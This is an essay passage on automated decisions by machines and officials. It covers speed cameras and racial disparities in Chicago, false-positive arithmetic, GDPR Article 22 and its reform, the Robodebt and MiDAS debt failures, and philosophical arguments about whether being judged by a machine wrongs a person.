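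Xu, Smart and colleagues (2024), in *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops*, estimated the racial makeup of drivers on Chicago roads and compared it with that of the people who got camera tickets or were stopped by police on the same roads. They used nearly 650,000 police stops and more than 700,000 tickets from about 160 cameras, according to Dean (2024) in *Study finds racial bias in traffic stops by Chicago police*.

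On roads where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers received about 54% of the camera tickets but accounted for about 70% of the police stops. A Black driver was therefore about 1.2 times as likely as another driver to get a camera ticket (54 ÷ 46) and about 2.3 times as likely to be stopped by police (70 ÷ 30). On roads where half the drivers were white, white drivers received around half the camera tickets and accounted for less than 20% of the police stops.

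These figures are estimates too. According to University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*, the researchers took the race of stopped drivers from police reports, but inferred the race of ticketed drivers from the area where the city mailed the ticket. They don't know why cameras ticketed Black drivers slightly more than expected, though a difference in age might explain it. Officers also stop people for many things besides speeding, so the stops and tickets aren't fully comparable. But only a large error could account for the whole gap between 1.2 and 2.3.

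In *Police stop more Black drivers, while speed cameras issue unbiased tickets* (Levinson, 2024), one of the researchers calls cameras "equal opportunity ticketers" and adds that they carry no risk of escalation. A police stop can turn violent, as several killings of Black drivers in the United States have shown. For a driver who fears this, a camera ticket in the mail is better than being stopped by an officer, even if the fine is the same.

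### How a camera that ignores race can burden Black neighbourhoods

In 2022 ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, published an analysis that seems to contradict the Chicago study. Between 2015 and 2019, households in the city's majority-Black postal areas received about four camera tickets each, while those in majority-white areas received fewer than two. Majority-Black areas had 27% of the households and 38% of the tickets. The figures cover red-light cameras as well as speed cameras.

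The two findings are compatible, because one compares tickets with the drivers on a road and the other compares them with the households in an area. For example, two speed cameras might each monitor a road used by 100,000 drivers, of whom 80% are Black on the first road and 20% on the second. The first road is wide and fast, and its camera issues 9,000 tickets. The second is narrow, and its camera issues 1,000. If each camera tickets Black drivers in proportion to their share of the traffic, they get 7,200 tickets on the first road and 200 on the second. Black drivers then get 74% of all the tickets while making up half of all the drivers, even though neither camera treats anyone differently by race.

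ProPublica describes two real examples in Chicago, both on roads with a 30 mph limit. One camera is in a majority-Black neighbourhood, beside a steel plant on a busy four-lane stretch of West 127th Street. The other is in a whiter and richer neighbourhood, on a two-lane stretch of West Montrose Avenue where drivers have to steer around a pedestrian island. In 2020 the first camera issued 22,389 tickets for driving at least 11 mph over the limit, and the second issued five.

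Chicago distributes its cameras roughly evenly between Black, Latino and white neighbourhoods, so their number doesn't explain the difference, but their exact positions might. The law allows the city to put speed cameras only near parks and schools, and the one on West 127th Street qualifies because a little-used cycle trail crosses the road. Road design is another possible explanation, since the ten speed cameras near parks that issued the most of these tickets were all on four-lane roads. Streetsblog Chicago (2022) disputes that road width is the cause. Population density may also matter, because people tend to drive faster where there are fewer pedestrians and less traffic.

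The same fine can also burden some people more than others. In Chicago a $100 ticket can grow to $244 with late penalties. Almost half the tickets that low-income residents receive incur such penalties, compared with 17% for upper-income residents. Rodney Perry, who had just left his job to start a company, received eight speeding tickets in 2021, five of them for driving 6 or 7 mph over the limit. After he fell behind on his camera tickets, the city clamped his car, and he had to borrow from his sister to get it back.

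The same problems would arise if officers enforced the speed limit. An officer on West 127th Street would also catch more speeding drivers than one on West Montrose Avenue, and the fines would be just as hard to pay. Police also choose where to enforce the law. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* found that, in ten cities, areas with 10% of the residents contained between 56% and 76% of speeding stops. But no officer could write 22,389 tickets a year, or about 61 a day. Automation magnifies the effect of a badly chosen site, so a city that installs cameras has more reason to check where the tickets go.

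Removing the cameras could hurt the same neighbourhoods. Black Chicagoans die in traffic crashes at twice the rate of white residents, and researchers at the University of Illinois Chicago estimated that the city's speed cameras reduced fatal and severe crashes by 15%. The mayor's policy chief told ProPublica that the best solution was to redesign the roads so that people drive more slowly and nobody is fined. The city was also planning a pilot scheme to halve fines for low-income residents. Either change would reduce the burden of fines without returning speed enforcement to officers.

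### One wrong notice in twenty

Even a very accurate camera can lead to many wrong notices. Suppose a million cars pass a camera and 20,000 of them are speeding. The camera flags 95% of the speeding cars, or 19,000. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 980,000, or 980. If every flag leads to a notice, the authority sends 19,980 notices, and 980 of them, about 4.9%, are wrong.

This camera gives the right answer for 99.8% of all cars, yet about one notice in twenty goes to somebody who wasn't speeding. The reason is that there are 49 times as many innocent drivers as speeding ones, so even a tiny error rate among them produces a lot of wrong notices. (A broken camera that never flagged anyone would be right about 98% of the cars.)

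Now suppose that, over the same period, an officer with a speed gun would have fined 100 of these drivers, one of them wrongly.

| | Camera | Officer |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding drivers fined | 19,000 | 99 |
| Innocent drivers fined | 980 | 1 |
| Share of speeding drivers fined | 95% | 0.5% |
| Share of fines that are wrong | 4.9% | 1% |

The camera is far better than the officer at catching speeding drivers, but a larger share of its fines are wrong. If a better camera flagged only 95 innocent drivers, about 0.5% of its fines would be wrong, half the officer's rate, but it would still fine 95 times as many innocent people as the officer. A machine can therefore be more accurate per fine than an officer and still wrongly fine more people, because it issues so many more fines.

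The errors may also fall repeatedly on the same people. If each innocent trip past the camera carries an independent 0.1% chance of a wrong notice, a woman who drives past it twice a day, 200 working days a year, has about a one in three chance of getting at least one that year, while her neighbour who works from home has no such risk. In Chicago during the pandemic, Black and Latino workers were less likely than others to have jobs they could do from home. In 2020 the ticketing rate in the city's majority-Black areas rose to more than three times the rate in majority-white areas.

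It is unclear what it would mean for a camera to make errors equally often for two groups. Suppose the same camera moves to a road where 100,000 of a million cars are speeding. It catches 95,000 of them and wrongly flags 900 of the other 900,000. An innocent driver runs the same risk of being flagged on both roads, but about 0.9% of the notices from the second road are wrong, compared with 4.9% from the first. To equalise these shares without changing anything on the first road or catching fewer speeding drivers, the authority would have to flag innocent drivers on the second road more than five times as often, which would be absurd. Huq reports a similar conflict for tools used in bail decisions, where the most common measures of false alarms can't all be equal across groups at once.

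### When the better decision still leaves a complaint

Despite these complications, the evidence from Florida and Chicago counts against a general preference for human decisions. Officers in Chicago stop Black drivers far more often than their share of the traffic would predict, so anyone who prefers officers to cameras on grounds of fairness has to justify that preference to those drivers. White drivers might get more tickets from cameras than from officers, but if officers used to let them off because of their race, they have no right to that advantage.

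The better-decision argument is strongest when a machine lowers every driver's risk of a wrongful fine, because each driver then has a reason to prefer it before anyone knows who will be wrongly fined. The argument is weaker when the machine reduces the total number of wrongful fines but raises some people's risk. Suppose a city's officers wrongly fine 1,000 people a year, spread across the city, while cameras would wrongly fine 600, all in one district where the radar is faulty. People in that district could fairly object despite the lower total.

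Huq agrees that such patterns can be seriously wrong, particularly when they reinforce inequalities between groups. He treats this as a problem of equity that accuracy can't resolve, and adds that going back to human decisions could produce the same pattern with more errors. This is a good argument against bringing the officers back, but it doesn't justify leaving the cameras as they are. The city could repair the radar instead, and the people in that district are entitled to ask why it hasn't.

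A driver might also want more than a correct result, such as an explanation or a hearing. Stone and Mittelstadt's example of a friend who is hopeless with money shows that making better decisions than someone doesn't by itself entitle you to decide for them. If a driver would still prefer an officer who was exactly as accurate as the camera, her reason can't be accuracy, so more accurate cameras won't change her mind.

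Accuracy still affects how much harm that preference does. If officers would wrongly fine 80 people where cameras would wrongly fine 50, and the two were otherwise equal, choosing officers would mean 30 more people paying fines they didn't owe. Anyone who still insists on officers has to believe that having a human decide justifies those extra fines, and has to be able to tell the people who pay them so.

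## How serious the harm is, and whether it can be undone

Counting the people wrongly fined by cameras and by officers doesn't measure how serious each mistake is. Thirty people who wrongly pay €104 each have lost much less than one person who wrongly spends a year in prison. Someone who accepts speed cameras and rejects parole by computer might therefore answer step 5 by saying that a fine is small and refundable. This is probably the difference most people would name first. But a small loss isn't always refundable, and even when a refund is possible in principle, it may be that nobody ever gets one.

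### A frozen account and a missed funeral

The size of a harm is how much worse off it makes a person, and its reversibility is how much of that loss a later correction could undo. Suppose a bank's fraud software freezes £20,000 in a customer's account for an hour and then releases it. The sum is large, but if she didn't need it in that hour, she has lost almost nothing. Now suppose a computer at a border wrongly flags a man, and guards hold him for two hours, so he misses his mother's funeral. The delay is short, but no later correction can let him attend.

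A fine is reversible mainly because the authority can refund the €104, possibly with interest. But the driver still loses the evening she spent writing to the prosecutor, and if the fine made her late with the rent, a refund two months later doesn't undo the letter she got from her landlord.

Whether a wrongly fined driver gets a refund also depends on how easily she can contest the fine. Even if the authority would repay anyone who proved that the radar was wrong, her loss is permanent if she has no way to prove it.

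The number of people affected matters too. Almost everyone would think it worse to wrongly take £1 million from one person than £1 from each of a million people, though the total is the same. But the £1 losses could easily continue for years before anyone corrected the error, because no one has much reason to complain about £1, whereas someone who loses £1 million will hire a lawyer.

### The fourth fine

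In a hypothetical country, each speeding offence carries a £100 fine and three penalty points, and a driver who collects twelve points within three years loses his licence for six months. A delivery driver who earns £2,000 a month already has three fines and nine points from the past three years. A fourth offence brings another £100 fine and the loss of his licence, and if his employer has no other work for him, he loses up to £12,000 in wages. The camera takes the same kind of reading each time, and the notices look alike. Anyone who thinks that machines may impose only small harms has to decide whether the harm from the fourth notice is small.

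It seems right to let cameras issue fines but have a person decide whether to take the licence away. This remedy only helps if that person can review the earlier fines. Perhaps the second was a mistake, and the driver paid it because contesting £100 wasn't worth a day's unpaid leave. By the time of the fourth, the deadline for contesting the second has passed and the authority may have deleted the photograph. The official sees twelve points and four undisputed offences, so a much more serious decision now relies on a finding of guilt that the driver treated as a minor expense.

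An authority could avoid this by letting drivers reopen an old fine when it first puts their licence at risk, which would mean keeping the evidence for years. Or it could attach points to a fine only if a person had properly examined the offence.

Surcharges like those in the Netherlands and Chicago also increase the fines of people who can't pay them. The harm therefore depends heavily on who receives the notice, and a number plate doesn't show whether that person can pay. But most of the increase comes from the collection rules, not the camera. A government could offer instalments on every fine, or stop adding surcharges to the debts of people who can't pay, without changing who or what decides that a driver was speeding.

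### What European law counts as significant

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR doesn't define these effects. The fullest official explanation is in the *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling*, which the Article 29 Working Party, a joint body of the EU's privacy regulators, adopted in 2017 and revised in February 2018.

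A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or legal status, for example by denying them housing benefit or refusing them entry to a country. An effect is similarly significant if it could greatly affect a person's circumstances or choices, last a long time, or exclude them from something. The guidelines mention decisions about credit, jobs, health services and university places.

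They also discuss speeding fines. A fine imposed purely on the evidence of a speed camera is an automated decision, but it doesn't necessarily involve profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone. It would involve profiling if the authority monitored a person's driving over time and based the amount of the fine on, say, previous offences.

The guidelines don't say whether an ordinary fine is serious enough for Article 22. It arguably is, because a fine of any size creates a legal duty to pay, which looks like a legal effect. But the regulators also insist that the article covers only serious effects, and a €46 fine for driving 5 km/h over the limit is far less serious than losing a housing benefit.

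The regulators add that processing with little effect on most people may have a significant effect on vulnerable ones. If this applies to fines, the same €95 notice could fall under Article 22 for a keeper who is in debt but not for a neighbour who isn't. The collection agency doesn't know who is in debt when it posts the notices, so the only safe course would be to treat every fine as significant.

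An authority can't avoid Article 22 by employing someone to approve the computer's results without scrutiny. Under the guidelines, a person with the authority and competence to change the decision must carry out a meaningful check, and should consider all the relevant data. The Dutch officer has the authority to drop a case, but it is less clear whether her check is meaningful, since the main evidence is a radar reading that she can't confirm from the photograph.

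Under the GDPR, a machine may make even a serious decision without a human, but whoever runs it must have a legal basis and let the person appeal to a human. The legal basis can be a contract that makes the decision necessary, the person's explicit consent, or a law that authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards. A camera scheme would rely on such a law, and the safeguards should include a chance to reach a human, put one's side and challenge the result.

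Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 forbids these decisions by default or only lets people object to them. Meyer, in *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?*, reported the case against reading it as a ban when the guidelines were still a draft. Eduardo Ustaran, a privacy lawyer, pointed out that the article is in a chapter on individual rights, and that the GDPR is unmistakable elsewhere when it prohibits something. The regulators kept interpreting the article as a ban, arguing that a prohibition protects people automatically. About 94% of Dutch traffic fines go uncontested, so a right that works only for people who invoke it would probably do nothing for most drivers.

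A separate directive, 2016/680, applies when police and other competent authorities use personal data to investigate, prosecute or punish crimes. Its provisions on automated decisions resemble those of the GDPR, but it has no exceptions for contracts or consent, which would make little sense for a suspect. Which of the two laws governs a camera fine depends on who issues it and whether speeding is a crime in that country. This can be awkward to settle, as with the Dutch fine, which is administrative in Dutch law but criminal for the purposes of a fair trial.

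### British and EU rules in late 2026

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since loosened its rules on automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D from 5 February 2026. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system that relies on safeguards. The stricter approach still applies to significant decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data, according to Chambers' *Key provisions of the Data Use and Access Act 2025*. Such data includes information about a person's health, ethnicity or religion.

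Oddly, the exception would impose stricter rules on a machine that takes account of medical emergencies than on one that fines everyone above the limit. The second needs no health data, but a machine that cancelled the hospital driver's fine after reading in her letter that her husband was having a heart attack would need it. This is partly hypothetical for speeding, because speeding is a crime in Britain and the police handle it under separate law-enforcement rules. Health data is subject to stricter rules because people have more to lose if a computer misuses their medical history than if it misuses their number plate. Still, a legislature that wants machines to take account of excuses will have to allow them to read about illness.

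Article 22 of the GDPR remains in force in the EU, but the European Commission proposed changing it in November 2025 as part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from Austria's Chamber of Labour, says the aim is to move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. *The Digital Omnibus*, by the digital rights network EDRi, calls the article one of the GDPR's key safeguards and treats the proposal as an attempt to weaken it.

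Several member states wanted to keep the ban. The April compromise in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) preserved a prohibition with limited exemptions, but it eased the exemption for contracts by clarifying that a company may rely on it even if a human could have made the decision. That concerns businesses and their customers, so it would not affect a speeding fine.

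Member states agreed a negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October 2026. The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own position, and negotiations can't start until it does (Rijo, 2026, *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*).

### When a wrong fine is not worth contesting

The UK and the EU both allow some machines to act without prior human approval, and rely on people to complain afterwards. Complaints can replace that approval only if the people who receive wrong decisions contest them, and many have good reasons not to.

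Suppose a woman is wrongly fined €104. Contesting the fine would take her six hours, which she values at €15 each, and she thinks she has a 60% chance of winning. She would spend €90 worth of time to save about €62 on average, so she pays. If the wrong demand were for €2,000, she would save €1,200 on average and would contest it. The small size of the fines was supposed to make automation acceptable, but it is also why mistakes go uncorrected.

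Some people contest small fines on principle, and an authority could make this quicker. Larger demands for money are worth contesting, but they often go to people who are ill, struggle with official letters, or fear upsetting the agency that pays their benefits.

A driver who appeals also needs evidence, and one who was doing 48 mph when the radar recorded 63 usually has no record of her own speed. She would need the device's calibration certificate and, ideally, the raw measurements from which it calculated the 63. If the manufacturer designed it to discard those measurements, even a judge with unlimited time could check little beyond the paperwork. Daniel Doty had a video of a stationary car, but a Baltimore driver whom the radar recorded at 38 mph instead of 30 would have had nothing so convincing. An authority that offers appeals in place of prior approval therefore ought to keep the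 raw data and hand it over. It should also bear the burden of proving the speed, since it owns the instrument.

Whether the loss begins before or after an appeal is heard also matters. If a driver doesn't have to pay until someone has heard her appeal, a human considers her case after the decision but before most of the harm happens, although only because she asked. If a benefits office stops a man's payments in January and hears his appeal in April, he has the same formal right to appeal, but he may have lost his flat by then.

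### Robodebt and MiDAS

Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments that it believed it had overpaid. Computers compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with the income in tax records. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax records usually showed only a total for the year. If the figures disagreed and the person didn't supply better ones, the system divided the yearly total by 26 and treated the result as the person's income for each fortnight.

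Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the remaining thirteen fortnights, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Her income averaged over the whole year is A$1,000 a fortnight. If her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 (a rule invented for the example), the system calculates that the agency overpaid her by A$450 a fortnight, or A$5,850 in all, even though she owes nothing.

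Australian officials used to investigate when a welfare recipient's reported income didn't match tax records, for instance by asking the employer for pay records. Robodebt, an automated debt recovery scheme, left that work to the recipients, some of whom had to find payslips from several years earlier. The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million, which it later refunded. But some young men had killed themselves after receiving the demands. Their families gave evidence to a royal commission, which reported in 2023 that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

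Some recipients appealed and won. In 2017 members of an administrative tribunal began ruling that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The department accepted these rulings for the people who had appealed, but kept averaging everyone else's income for more than two years. An appeal can correct one person's case without fixing the fault that caused it, unless someone has a duty to ask who else the fault affected.

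Michigan's unemployment agency made a similar mistake, but its accusation was more serious. From 2013 to 2015 its MiDAS software searched claims for discrepancies and, in many cases, found people guilty of fraud with no human involved. One cause was again averaging, since the software spread the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly across its weeks. Another was that the software could find claimants guilty if they didn't answer a questionnaire within ten days, even though it often sent the questionnaire to an online account they had stopped checking once they found work. The penalty was up to four times the alleged overpayment, and the agency took it from people's wages and tax refunds.

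The agency later reviewed 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made alone and found that about 93% were wrong. Of the cases it reviewed in which an employee had played some part, about 44% were wrong. Human involvement seems to have greatly reduced errors, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Even so, nobody should use a process that is wrong this often to accuse people of fraud.

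Neither system needed artificial intelligence or difficult mathematics. The averaging rule was complete and easy to apply, so it would have passed a test of only whether a rule could settle the case. But it was a bad way to find out what someone earned in a given fortnight, whereas a working radar set does measure the speed the driver is accused of.

Speed camera enforcement does not entirely avoid the other fault, of treating silence as guilt. A Dutch vehicle keeper who ignores the notice also ends up owing the fine, and then surcharges. The difference is that an officer has looked at some evidence of an offence before the notice is sent, and the first demand is for €104.

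An automatic conviction could avoid the problem. Suppose a court's website let people accused of fishing without a licence plead guilty and accept a standard fine from the computer, or choose to go before a magistrate instead. Some innocent people would still plead guilty to get it over with, particularly if a magistrate might fine them more. But the computer could convict only people who had read the charge and admitted it, whereas MiDAS could decide that someone had committed fraud even if they had never seen the question.

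### A rough measure of uncorrected harm

To compare schemes like these, one can multiply four numbers: how many decisions a scheme makes, the share that are wrong, the average harm of a wrong decision, and the share of wrong decisions that nobody ever corrects. The figures in the table are invented.

| | Speeding fines | Benefit debts |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Share that are wrong | 1% | 30% |
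| Harm per wrong decision | £100 | £2,000 |
| Share never corrected | 50% | 80% |
| Uncorrected harm | £500,000 | £4.8 million |
| Uncorrected harm per decision | £0.50 | £480 |

The benefits scheme makes a hundredth as many decisions and does nearly ten times as much uncorrected harm.

The measure can also help decide where to assign human reviewers. Suppose a reviewer costs £30 an hour. Spending one minute on each fine would cost £500,000, which equals all the uncorrected harm, so the review would break even only if it caught every mistake that now goes uncorrected. It would catch far fewer, because a photograph can't confirm the speeds. Spending forty minutes on each benefit debt would cost £200,000, and would pay for itself if it prevented one in 24 of the mistakes that now go uncorrected. On these figures, money for reviewers would be far better spent on the debts, and the fines scheme's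 own money would be better spent on testing the radar.

The last factor, the share of wrong decisions that are corrected, is the hardest to estimate because there is no record of the mistakes nobody noticed. The share of appeals that succeed is not a substitute. An authority would have to draw a random sample of old decisions, investigate each one thoroughly, and count how many of the wrong ones it had already corrected.

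The total counts no harm to a man who gets his £2,000 back after a year, although he went without it for that year. It treats £100 as the same loss for a surgeon and for someone who can't pay the rent. It also leaves out whatever good the scheme does, including the crashes that cameras prevent, and doesn't show how the harm is spread. In the table, the fines leave 5,000 people £100 worse off each, and the debts leave 2,400 people £2,000 worse off each. Someone who thinks every wrongful punishment is an injustice, whatever its size, might worry more about the 5,000.

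Harms that money can't repair are also hard to measure this way. For wrongful years in prison, the share of harm never corrected has to be set at 100%, because releasing a prisoner doesn't give back the lost year, and any monetary value put on that year would be disputed.

### Whether there is a line

Article 22 treats significance as a threshold, which is necessary in practice because an authority either provides the safeguards or doesn't. Morally, a sharp threshold would be strange, because it would mean that letting a machine fine somebody £99 could be acceptable when letting it fine them £101 was wrong.

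If machines could make only decisions that someone can fully undo, they could make almost none. A driver who wins her appeal has still lost the evening she spent on it. A workable rule would have to forbid only large irreversible losses, and someone would have to decide how large a loss must be to count.

A more useful test is whether a person can get a hearing before the serious harm occurs. With a speeding fine she usually can, provided she knows about it and the authority waits to collect the money. With a wrongful refusal of parole she can't, because the harm is the days she spends in prison waiting for the hearing, and if the harm is death she can't be heard afterwards. The answer depends partly on procedure, so an authority can sometimes arrange for the hearing to come first. If Australia had suspended every disputed debt until an official had checked the person's actual pay records,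 the same computers would have done far less damage.

The seriousness of a harm is a reason to decide carefully, but it doesn't establish that a person should decide. Suppose a parole board refuses 15% of the prisoners it ought to release, and a machine would refuse 5% of them. The worse it is to spend an extra year in prison, the stronger the case for the machine. Someone who objects to the machine because the harm is serious therefore also needs to argue that human approval would catch its mistakes, or that people have some other reason to want a human involved when the stakes are high.

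One careless averaging rule harmed hundreds of thousands of people before anyone stopped it, far more than a careless official could harm through his own caseload. A machine's true error rate is uncertain until it has a long record, and if the estimate is badly wrong, it will be wrong for everyone at once. That risk justifies trying the machine on a few hundred cases with humans checking each one, and keeping the human checks for as long as they find mistakes. It no longer justifies them once they stop finding mistakes and careful audits of the same cases find none either.

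## Whether being judged by a machine is a wrong in itself

Suppose a state has let a computer decide parole for ten years, and auditors who recheck a sample every year have never found a mistake. The computer releases exactly the prisoners whom a wise and unhurried board would have released. Many people would still feel that a person should decide whether a man stays in prison. If they are right, being judged by a machine wrongs him even when the decision is correct.

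Several philosophers and lawyers have tried to explain what that wrong is. They mostly write about soldiers, judges and doctors, but some of their arguments seem to apply to speed cameras too. Someone who wants to keep the cameras and ban the parole computer could say that a speeding fine expresses little or no condemnation, that no official stands in a special relation to the driver, or that lawmakers supplied the reasons for the fine in advance. The reason she gives must exempt the camera without also exempting the parole computer. To keep the comparison fair, we can assume that no officer looks at the camera's photograph.

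### A soldier who obeys the rules without caring

Purves and colleagues object that autonomous weapons can't act for the right reasons, which would be true even of one that never hit the wrong target:

1. Whoever decides to kill someone ought to do it for the right reasons.
2. A machine can't act for the right reasons, because it can't treat anything as a reason.
3. So it is wrong in at least one respect to let a machine decide to kill someone, even if killing that person is justified.

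Purves and colleagues support this by imagining a sociopathic soldier who obeys the rules of war but isn't moved by moral reasons. An army might get good results from him, yet most people would be uneasy about sending him to kill, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting thousands like him. But they think this objection could be outweighed if autonomous weapons made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

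If we replace "kill" with "fine", the second premise is still true, since a radar set doesn't treat anything as a reason, but the first is much less plausible. If a clerk stamps speeding fines only for her wages, a driver who was speeding has no grounds to complain about that. People's reasons for acting seem to matter more when more is at stake.

Another reason the objection may not apply to a speed camera is that the camera chooses so little. Purves and colleagues accept that their objection doesn't apply to an ordinary landmine but does apply to one with sensors that could tell soldiers from civilians, because only the second chooses whom to kill. They add that the second might still be an improvement overall. A camera with a fixed threshold resembles the ordinary mine. If engineers designed it to recognise emergencies, it would treat drivers better but, oddly, become more objectionable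 in this one respect.

Another defence is that lawmakers had the right reasons, such as preventing crashes, and the camera only carries out their decision. This works when those reasons apply to the driver. They apply to a woman doing 60 because she is impatient, but not to the man who accelerated to escape a lorry, since he was preventing a crash. Lawmakers' reasons are also not always good. Dutch ministers raised fines partly to close gaps in the budget. A keeper who pays more because of this has a complaint against the ministers, and an officer at the roadside couldn't remedy it.

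*Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022), a reply to this argument, points out that real soldiers probably act for the right reasons but might not. It argues that a machine that can't act for the wrong reason is morally preferable to them, and that preferring soldiers solely for their reasons would be justified only if the soldiers were ideal.

This reply is at least as strong for traffic police. Suppose an officer sees two drivers speeding equally and stops only one, because that driver is Black. The fine is correct, but the officer imposed it for a vile reason. A camera would have fined both drivers and had no reasons at all. Anyone who thinks a decider's reasons matter should find the officer's fine worse than the camera's, and the study of Lyft drivers in Florida suggests that such fines are not rare. The argument may still give us some reason to keep machines from deciding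 to kill or imprison people, but it supports human deciders only if few of them act from bad motives.

### Cruise missiles, fences and letters

A different objection concerns the relation between the person who does harm and the person who suffers it. In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) bases it on an essay by the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who held that even enemies in war must treat each other as persons. Nagel wrote that whatever one does to someone intentionally "should manifest an attitude to him rather than just to the situation".

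1. Someone who deliberately harms a person must direct the harm at him as a person, in a way that he could recognise.
2. When a machine selects the person, no human being stands in this relation to him.
3. So the machine's attack disrespects him, however reliably it picks legitimate targets.

Sparrow himself finds the weak point in the second premise. It treats the robot as the killer, but we could equally treat it as a tool an officer uses to kill. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who is there, and a landmine kills anyone who steps on it. If the people who use these weapons can respect their victims in Nagel's sense, it isn't clear why a commander who launches a robot can't. Sparrow adds that the comparison may only make people more uncomfortable with landmines.

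MacIntosh similarly argues that sending a robot into battle is ethically not much different from sending a soldier, because either way someone appoints an agent to act for them. But a soldier can see the target as a person and may refuse to shoot, whereas nobody at the scene can do that if the commander sends a robot.

Peaceful institutions also harm people without meeting them. A tax office demands money by letter, and a spiked fence cuts a climber whom its owner has never seen. An official may have read the taxpayer's file before writing, so the letter shows only that the person who decides needn't be present. The fence is more like an automatic fine, because nobody made a decision about this particular climber. It is probably acceptable because he could see the spikes and choose not to climb.

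A driver is usually in a similar position to someone facing a fence, because a sign tells her the limit and she can slow down. A keeper who lent his car to a friend has a better complaint, because he wasn't there to slow down. A prisoner can't avoid the parole computer by behaving differently when he reaches it, and he can't leave. The comparison with a fence therefore supports most speeding fines but not parole by computer.

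Sparrow gives a further reason to see the camera as a tool. By his definition, nobody can be certain whom an autonomous weapon will attack, or why, even when it works perfectly. The more complex its choices, the harder it is to believe that it merely carries out its commander's intentions. A camera that applies a 50 km/h threshold leaves almost no such uncertainty, so it carries out lawmakers' intentions about as directly as a machine can.

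Sparrow argues that even if the robot is only a tool, choosing that tool may express disrespect. Mutilating an enemy's corpse causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because of the contempt it expresses. Sparrow thinks that making people liable to be killed by robots treats them like vermin. He concedes that what counts as disrespect depends partly on convention, and takes public hostility to such weapons as evidence that convention counts their use as disrespectful.

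By convention, a company that dismisses a woman by text message after twenty years insults her, even if her severance pay is the same as it would have been after a meeting, while a dentist who texts her an appointment reminder doesn't. By present conventions, a small fine in the post is more like the dentist's message. The drivers surveyed in Queensland did rate police fines as more respectful than camera fines, but the difference was modest.

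An objection based on convention can weaken as people get used to a practice. If everyone found parole by computer normal in fifty years, it might no longer express disrespect, and this version of the objection would no longer apply. Sparrow would say that the duty to respect people is deeper than the conventions for showing it, as with the treatment of corpses. He admits that relying on convention makes the case against autonomous weapons much weaker than critics might like, but he thinks it is strong enough to justify a treaty banning them.

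### Whether a speeding fine condemns the driver

Many philosophers think that a punishment differs from a fee because it expresses condemnation. If one man pays £500 for a parking permit and another pays a £500 fine for assault, they lose the same amount, but a court has told only the second that he did wrong. A machine could print the words "you ought to be ashamed", but it can't blame anyone. So if a decision ought to condemn someone, a person has to make it, or at least adopt it as her own.

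This would exempt speed cameras if a speeding fine is more like a fee. The Dutch scheme gives some support to this view, because it covers only conduct that its advisory committee considers ethically neutral and charges the vehicle's keeper no matter who was driving. It would be absurd to blame a man for his friend's speeding, so a fine that condemned the keeper would condemn some people who did nothing wrong.

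Penalty points are harder to describe as a fee. A driver can buy as many parking permits as she can afford, but under a points system she may lose her licence for a fourth speeding offence however rich she is, so the state is evidently not selling her permission to speed. Disqualification may protect other road users, but its fixed term makes it look more like punishment. A driver disqualified for six months gets her licence back after six months, whether or not she has become more careful, whereas a man who lost his because of failing eyesight, without being blamed, could get it back when his sight improved. The claim that speeding penalties express no condemnation is therefore plausible for a single small fine, doubtful for points and weak for disqualification.

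It is also harder to defend when a judge imposes the same fine in person. Suppose two women drive at 60 in a 50 zone on the same morning. One gets a €95 fine in the post. The other appears before a judge, who tells her that she put children in danger and fines her €95. The offence and the fine are the same, but only the second woman has to listen to someone blame her.

If the first woman's fine is acceptable because nobody condemned her, then the authority made it acceptable by leaving out the judge, and a government could do the same for any sentence. It could post a burglar a printed form that sends him to prison for two years without commenting on what he did. Most people would find that worse than an ordinary sentence, because the state would be locking him up without telling him that he had done wrong.

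It therefore matters whether a decision should express condemnation, not whether it does. Driving at 60 in a 50 zone hardly calls for condemnation, and the judge could have left out the lecture. A standard letter would seem too little for driving at 110 past a school, which does call for condemnation, partly because the children's parents have an interest in hearing someone express it. The Dutch scheme mostly avoids the problem because it covers only minor offences.

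This objection applies to criminal sentences, but perhaps not to parole. The court has already condemned the prisoner, and a parole board mainly has to estimate whether it is safe to release him. Refusing parole to a man who might reoffend doesn't have to mean blaming him again, so anyone who wants to keep computers out of that decision needs a different reason.

### What a judge owes a defendant

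Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, finds such a wrong in the duties that come with certain roles. A doctor has duties to her own patients that she doesn't have to strangers, and a judge has duties to the defendants in her courtroom. One of these duties is to show what the philosopher Stephen Darwall called recognition respect, which people deserve simply because they are human moral agents.

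1. Judges, doctors and others in such roles owe recognition respect to the people they make decisions about.
2. In at least some high-stakes cases, this requires someone to appreciate what the decision will mean for that person's life and to take responsibility for it.
3. A machine can't do this, and an official who merely reports its answer doesn't.
4. So leaving such a decision to a machine fails to respect the person, even if the decision is correct.

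Susienka calls the second requirement "bearing the moral weight". She distinguishes it from having someone to blame for mistakes, because the failure she describes occurs when there is no mistake. Sending every defendant to the same unbiased machine would treat them all alike, but it would not help, because none of them would have a judge who recognised them as an equal in a vulnerable position.

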